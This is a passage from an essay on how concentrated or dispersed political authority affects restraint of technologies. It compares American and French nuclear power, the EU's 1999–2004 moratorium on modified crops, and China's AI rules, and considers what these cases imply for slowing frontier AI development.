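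In *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, Delmas and Heiman (2001) attribute much of the difference to how the two countries divided authority. An American company needed one federal licence to build a reactor and another to operate it. The public had at least six formal opportunities to take part in the process, and opponents who thought officials had ignored them could sue. About half the states claimed some authority over where reactors could go, and six stopped approving new ones.

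State commissions also decided whether a company could charge its customers for a reactor, and they could refuse after the company had spent the money. Louisiana's commission ruled that a $1.4 billion investment in the River Bend plant had been imprudent. It said it could judge a company's decision in hindsight, even if the decision had been reasonable at the time.

Even when opponents lost these disputes, the delay was expensive. Between 1954 and 1979, the average time from ordering a reactor to running it rose from just over three years to almost 13 in the United States, and from two years to six in France. A company that borrowed $1 billion at 10 per cent interest would owe $1.8 billion after six years and $3.5 billion after 13. In practice companies borrow gradually, so the difference would be smaller, but the extra interest could still make a reactor unprofitable.

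French opponents of nuclear power had far fewer ways to delay new plants. The state owned both the electricity company, EDF, and the company that built its reactors. Local officials collected written comments on each proposed plant but held no hearings, and the government never refused a licence. Courts suspended construction permits only twice, and the highest administrative court lifted both suspensions within six months.

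French public support for nuclear power fell from 74 per cent in 1974 to 47 per cent in 1978, and one person died at a large protest in 1977. A similar loss of public confidence therefore had very different effects in the two countries.

### Demand, money and cost

American companies had other reasons to stop building. In the early 1970s they expected peak electricity demand to grow by about 7 per cent a year, enough to double it in a decade. By 1982 regional forecasts ranged from 1.8 to 4.2 per cent. At 3 per cent, demand would grow by only about a third in ten years, which made many of the reactors on order unnecessary.

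The Energy Information Administration examined why companies had cancelled the 100 reactors. Most cancellations had more than one reason:

| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | About 50 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 |
| Another source of power had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused permission | 6 |

Companies never gave regulation as the only reason for a cancellation, and very few cancellations were due to an outright state veto. But the reasons for cancelling overlap, since slow licensing makes a reactor more expensive and lenders more nervous. The figures also rely largely on what the companies said, and a company might rather blame falling demand than its own poor planning.

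The sociologist Campbell (1986), in *The state, capital formation, and industrial planning*, emphasised that the French state was much better able to finance nuclear power than the American government was. American companies depended on private investors and on state commissions, which from 1969 granted only about 60 per cent of the price increases they requested. This is partly another effect of dispersed authority, because each commission had to answer to local customers. But the publicly owned Tennessee Valley Authority could raise money easily and still cancelled reactors when demand fell.

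The timing also weakens the argument that lawsuits stopped the industry. Delmas and Heiman report that cases against the federal nuclear regulator rose from 15 in 1975 to 83 in 1982, but new orders had already collapsed by 1975. Congress didn't abolish the powerful committee that had overseen nuclear policy until 1977. Courts began to make licensing harder in 1971, so they may have discouraged some orders, but the later lawsuits can help explain only why companies abandoned reactors they had already ordered.

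France's centralised system controlled costs less well than its admirers sometimes suggest. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler 2010) attributes fast construction to centralised decisions, standard designs and stable regulation, but finds that real costs rose anyway. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* responds that earlier studies exaggerated the increase and that builders learned from repeating the same type of reactor. Standard designs may therefore have helped France as much as the lack of vetoes. Campbell also blamed the American industry's troubles partly on its failure to standardise.

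Jasper objected to explanations based only on political and economic structures. After about 100 interviews in France, Sweden and the United States, he concluded that culture and the choices of individual leaders mattered too. Sweden finished the reactors it had planned but decided to give up nuclear power by 2010, a deadline it later abandoned. France had few fossil fuels, and its leaders, who saw nuclear power as a route to independence, built more reactors than the country needed.

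The American case is still good evidence that dispersed authority can hold back a technology, but it does not show that dispersed authority was enough by itself. Under the same constitution, the United States built more reactors than any other country up to the mid-1970s, while a single commission and a single congressional committee dominated nuclear policy and few people objected. Courts and states obstructed construction more in the 1970s as opposition grew, but from 1973 falling demand forecasts also gave companies their own reasons to cancel.

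Concentrated authority may also have made the French programme less responsive to accidents. Delmas and Heiman speculate that if the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had happened in France, the government might have kept it secret. They think a disaster as large as Chernobyl would have been impossible to hide and would have quickly ended the programme. This is only a prediction from their model, but it suggests that a government able to ignore its critics may also miss smaller warnings that could lead it to change course.

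### Europe stops approving modified crops

The European Union approved 18 genetically modified organisms between 1994 and 1998, then none until 2004. Like American reactors, modified crops needed permission before companies could use them, and dispersed authority made permission hard to get.

To have a crop approved, a company applied to one member state. If another state objected, the European Commission put a proposal to a committee of national representatives, which could approve it with 62 of 87 votes, according to BioWorld. If the committee did not approve it, the proposal went to the Council, where ministers voted under the same rule. If they also failed to decide, the Commission itself could approve the crop.

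In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would suspend new approvals until the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing modified products, according to a Canadian government *Chronology*. Larger countries had more votes. These five had 30 between them and the other ten had 57, five fewer than approval required. A third of the governments could therefore block approval in both the committee and the Council.

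But the reluctant governments could not legally stop the Commission from approving modified crops. It had approved a modified maize in 1997 without the support of most governments, which caused an outcry, and after 1998 it chose not to do so again. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the moratorium as a political decision to withhold approvals until stricter rules were in place. *Division of powers between the EU and the Member States* explains that the moratorium continued after the EU adopted a stricter directive in 2001 because the reluctant governments also wanted the labelling and tracing rules first.

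The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, challenging the general halt, delays to particular products and bans that some European countries had imposed on crops the EU had already approved. The Commission denied that there had ever been a ban and pointed to more than 30 approved products, according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal*. But some of those approvals came as late as January 2006, well after the period in dispute.

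In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had in practice operated a general moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003. According to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, the panel ruled that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in the approval process. InforMEA reports that the panel also found that none of the disputed national bans was based on a proper risk assessment. The panel imposed no sanctions. Lieberman and Zito observed in *Contested frames* that modified foods were still hard to find in European shops four years later.

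The moratorium had ended before the panel ruled. Scott reports in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that on 19 May 2004 the Commission approved a pest-resistant sweetcorn made by Syngenta, after both the committee and the Council failed to reach a decision. Two months later ministers could neither approve nor block another modified maize, NK603, and that decision also passed to the Commission.

Governments had not agreed to lift the moratorium and were still deadlocked, but the Commission was again willing to use its power to decide. LSE's *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement* (2017) points out that approvals under this system depended on there being too little opposition rather than enough support. A government that abstained therefore made approval easier, although it could tell voters it hadn't approved anything.

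The same deadlock led to restraint until 2004 and to approvals afterwards. How much a permission requirement restrains therefore depends on the rule for what happens when the bodies concerned can't agree. If the Commission had needed the governments' consent, the moratorium could have continued. In 2005, 22 governments voted to keep several national bans that the Commission wanted to lift, according to LabOnline's *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs*. Dispersed authority was more effective in that case because a large majority wanted the bans to stay.

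The halt restrained the technology much less outside Europe. The three countries that complained to the WTO grew about 80 per cent of the world's modified crops. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant-science business to the United States, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. A similar European halt on AI products could keep them off the market there for years without stopping developers elsewhere from building better models.

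### What China restricts

China's central government can impose rules without waiting for an opposition party, an independent court or a state legislature. In August 2021 it announced a limit of three hours of online gaming in a normal week for children, which took effect two days later. Its rules for generative AI took four months from draft to enforcement in 2023. The EU's AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and the US Congress has not passed a general AI law.

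| In force from | What the Chinese rules cover |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Algorithms that recommend videos, news and products |
| January 2023 | Deepfakes and other synthetic media |
| August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public |
| September 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content |
| July 2026 | AI services that imitate human companions |

The 2023 rules require generative AI services to respect "core socialist values". Developers must remove illegal content, and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. This is close to a system of prior permission. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August, after it had official approval.

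The rules on human-like services have also changed what companies offer. Under a December 2025 draft, providers would have to watch for emotional dependence and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents because of the new rules. American states have regulated AI companions too, but no American body could have imposed such a rule on the whole country so quickly.

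None of these rules limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may train the next one. The 2023 rules don't apply to research and development that a company doesn't release to the public. The authorities have approved services freely, registering 302 by the end of 2024. Because one authority controls approval, it can let the industry grow while blocking the content it dislikes.

The rules may still slow developers a little. Staff who test a chatbot for forbidden political answers can't spend that time improving it, and a delayed launch delays revenue. But Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind the American frontier despite years of regulation, and limited access to advanced chips is a more obvious reason for the gap. The government also wants people to use AI much more, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than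 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

China has sometimes accepted slower development for reasons unrelated to safety. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. This made Chinese companies rely more on domestic processors, which should help the country become independent of American suppliers but could hold back its AI developers in the meantime. The leadership can clearly impose burdens on its AI companies, but so far it has done so for political control, social order and self-sufficiency, not to slow frontier AI development.

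### The American President

The President's power over AI is narrower, but its use also depends heavily on what one person wants, as Trump showed when he repealed Biden's reporting rules. The order against Fable 5 suggests that Trump's reluctance to slow the industry isn't due to a lack of power to act against a company.

Trump has said he doesn't want a general slowdown. On 26 September 2026 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Three days later, on the day he signed the voluntary White House accord, he promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

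Giving the President sole authority over American AI policy would therefore probably reduce restraint at present. California, New York and Illinois could no longer keep frontier laws that the White House disliked. A different President might use the same authority to impose limits that Congress would never pass. The case for concentrating power to restrain AI thus depends partly on who would hold that power after the next election.

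China and the United States are discussing AI incidents, and an agreement between them could change both leaders' preferences by reducing their fear of falling behind. Xi Jinping would face far fewer domestic obstacles to carrying it out than the US president would. But neither leader has announced a limit on frontier development, though each could already do more to slow his country's developers.

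### Veto players and environmental policy

Three countries' nuclear policies and one European moratorium are too few cases to support a general rule. Studies of environmental policy cover many more countries, and pollution poses a similar problem because companies can usually pollute until a law stops them.

In 2014 the political scientist Nathan Madden found that governments in developed democracies adopted fewer climate policies when they had more veto players. Veto player theory predicts this when a country needs new laws to restrain an activity. The finding supports the view that dispersed authority will hinder limits on AI.

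However, concentrating power doesn't reliably produce strict environmental rules. In 2007 the economists Per Fredriksson and Jim Wollscheid compared democracies with autocracies, where usually fewer independent actors can block a policy. Democracies had stricter environmental policies, but parliamentary democracies accounted for most of the difference. Democracies with a separately elected president and legislature often had policies no stricter than those of autocracies. This may be because parliamentary governments can pass laws fairly easily but also have to satisfy voters who suffer from pollution.

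In a study of 185 countries from 1990 to 2004, Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer found that democracies made stronger political commitments to limit climate change, but democracy had no clear effect on emissions. A count of laws can therefore exaggerate restraint. With AI, too, a country could pass many rules on labels and safety reports while its developers trained larger models every year.

Voters can also often see or smell pollution, and limiting it locally brings some local benefit, whereas a country that slows AI alone may gain little safety. These studies are therefore better evidence about how governments make rules than about which governments would slow AI.

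### When building needs permission

The earlier examples of default rules suggested that dispersed authority favours restraint when building needs several bodies' consent, and favours going ahead when stopping needs their consent. These cases fit that pattern. Under concentrated authority, the default rule matters much less, because whoever is in charge can change it.

Suppose a single ruler is equally likely to favour building or restraint. Now replace the ruler with five bodies that have the same even chance of favouring either, decide independently and must all agree to change the default. The chance that building goes ahead is then:

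| Who decides | Building needs permission | Building is allowed until someone stops it |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 50% | 50% |
| Five bodies that must all agree | 3% | 97% |

American reactors needed licences and European modified crops needed approval, so objections could cause long delays. In the United States, however, a developer can train a frontier AI model without a licence. China requires permission for public chatbots, but a government that wants a strong AI industry can grant it easily.

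Real institutions don't decide independently of one another, and they can all come to want the same thing. Germany divides power among coalition parties, two legislative chambers and 16 states, yet within months of the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan it agreed to close its nuclear plants. The last ones shut in April 2023. A dispersed system can stop a technology even without a permission rule if enough of those with vetoes turn against it.

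A government with concentrated authority can also reverse its policy. In 2014 President Hollande's government decided to cut nuclear power's share of French electricity to 50 per cent by 2025. In February 2022 President Macron instead announced six new reactors, with perhaps eight more to follow. Parliament still had to change some laws, but French nuclear policy again followed what the country's leaders wanted.

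This makes a powerful leader's promise of restraint less dependable. Delmas and Heiman cite the economists Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller, who argued that governments make more credible promises to investors when they divide power and have independent courts. The same reasoning applies to a promise to hold back AI. China could halt its developers faster than the United States could, but its leaders could also let them resume without a legislature's genuine consent.

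The American system offers more protection only if the promise is in a statute. In 2019 Trump withdrew the United States from a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles without asking Congress. He could probably leave an AI treaty in the same way, but AI companies would still have to obey any limits Congress had written into domestic law.
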